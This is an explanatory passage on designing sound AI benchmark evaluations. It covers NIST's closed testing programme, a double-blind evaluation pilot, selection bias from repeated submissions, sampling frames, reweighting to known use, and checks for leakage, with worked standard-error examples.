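NIST's 2026 evaluation programme guards against leakage by keeping its questions secret from developers. Data owners submit an unpublished dataset with a task, developers submit models, and NIST runs the tests in its own closed environment. According to NIST's road map (2026), the programme began with three tests and results from one model and aims for hundreds of datasets and tasks.

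Keeping the questions secret does not make them representative. The programme's first subjects are quantum dots, genomics and video events, and NIST's *FAQs* warn readers not to expect similar performance on new data and tasks. They add that some generalisation might become possible once there are many datasets.

Developers of commercial models are often unwilling to hand them over to evaluators. In *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) describe a pilot at Google DeepMind that ran the model on the questions inside a sealed computing environment, so the evaluator could not see the model and the developer could not see the questions. OpenMined gives the details in *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*. The pilot tested Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite on unreleased prompts from the Singapore AI Safety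 Institute and MLCommons, an industry group that publishes benchmarks.

Even a sealed test starts to overstate performance if developers keep using its scores to choose between versions. With the running example's standard error of 0.86 points for the corpus average, a developer who submits 20 equally good versions can expect the highest-scoring one to score about 1.6 points too high by chance. Over time, developers also settle on methods that happen to suit the test. Bean and colleagues regard this as a form of contamination that can occur even when everyone acts in good faith.

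### Defining the domain and drawing from it

The best way to support a claim about a domain is to write down what belongs to it before collecting any questions. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which introduces draft guidance, likewise puts defining the objective and selecting benchmarks before running the evaluation. The evaluator then needs a *sampling frame*, which is a list or near-list of the domain's members to draw from.

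A hospital could build its corpus by drawing 500 questions at random from last year's log of staff questions, with personal details removed. The standard error for the population average would then apply to the model's average score on all the questions in the log. The log would still leave out questions that staff gave up asking because the old software answered them badly, and next year's questions may differ from last year's. A subject such as chemistry has no log, so an evaluator could instead draw topics from the syllabuses of several universities and have people write questions on each, though the result would still depend on the writers.

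### Reweighting to known use

If the corpus already exists, the evaluator can change the weight of each kind of question to match the domain. This resembles the correction for unequal inclusion probabilities, but the weights come from outside the corpus:

$$\hat{\mu}_{\text{domain}} = \sum_k W_k\,\bar{y}_k$$

Here $W_k$ is the share of the domain's questions that are of kind k, and $\bar{y}_k$ is the model's average on that kind. In the corpus with too many easy questions, the weighted estimate is 0.5 × 80 + 0.5 × 40 = 60%, which is correct. Under rotation, its standard error is about 2.3 points instead of 1.8, because the weighting makes 100 hard questions count for half the score.

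The weights are usually estimates too. If the evaluator found the even split by classifying 200 logged questions, the share of hard ones has a standard error of 3.5 points. Each one-point change in that share moves the result by 0.4 points, so this contributes a standard error of 1.4 points and brings the overall standard error to 2.7.

Reweighting works only for differences that someone has labelled, and only if the hard questions in the corpus resemble the hard questions in the domain. It cannot correct for a kind of question that the corpus lacks. Suppose a tenth of the hospital's questions involve an image and the corpus contains none. If the model averages 60% on the rest, its average over all the hospital's questions could be anywhere from 54% to 64%, before allowing for sampling error.

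### A second corpus and new questions

To check whether a corpus is unusual, other people can build a second one from the same written definition. Suppose the model scores 72% on one and 64% on the other, each with 500 questions and five answers per question. The 8-point difference has a standard error of 2.5 points, so it is too large to attribute to chance. The two teams must have understood the domain differently.

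Comparing two corpora can reveal such a problem but cannot measure it well. If each corpus counts as one observation, the 95% interval around the average of 68% extends about 51 points either way, too wide to be useful. With five corpora that varied as much as these two, it would extend about 7 points either way. Teams that draw on the same textbooks may also have the same blind spots, in which case their agreement would be weak evidence.

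Checking for leakage requires questions that were written after the model's training ended or were never published. Bean and colleagues recommend keeping a set of questions back from the start for this purpose. Suppose the model scores 72% on the 500 old questions and 65% on 250 new ones. The drop of 7 points has a standard error of 3.1, so chance is unlikely to explain it, but the new questions may be harder.

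An older model, trained before either set existed, can help separate these explanations. If it scores 60% on the old questions and 56% on the new ones, the new set is probably about 4 points harder, which leaves 3 points that leakage could explain. With a standard error of about 3 points, that difference could easily be due to chance, so a convincing check would need many more new questions. Each test on a hosted model also exposes the questions, so the evaluator will need a fresh batch for every new version.
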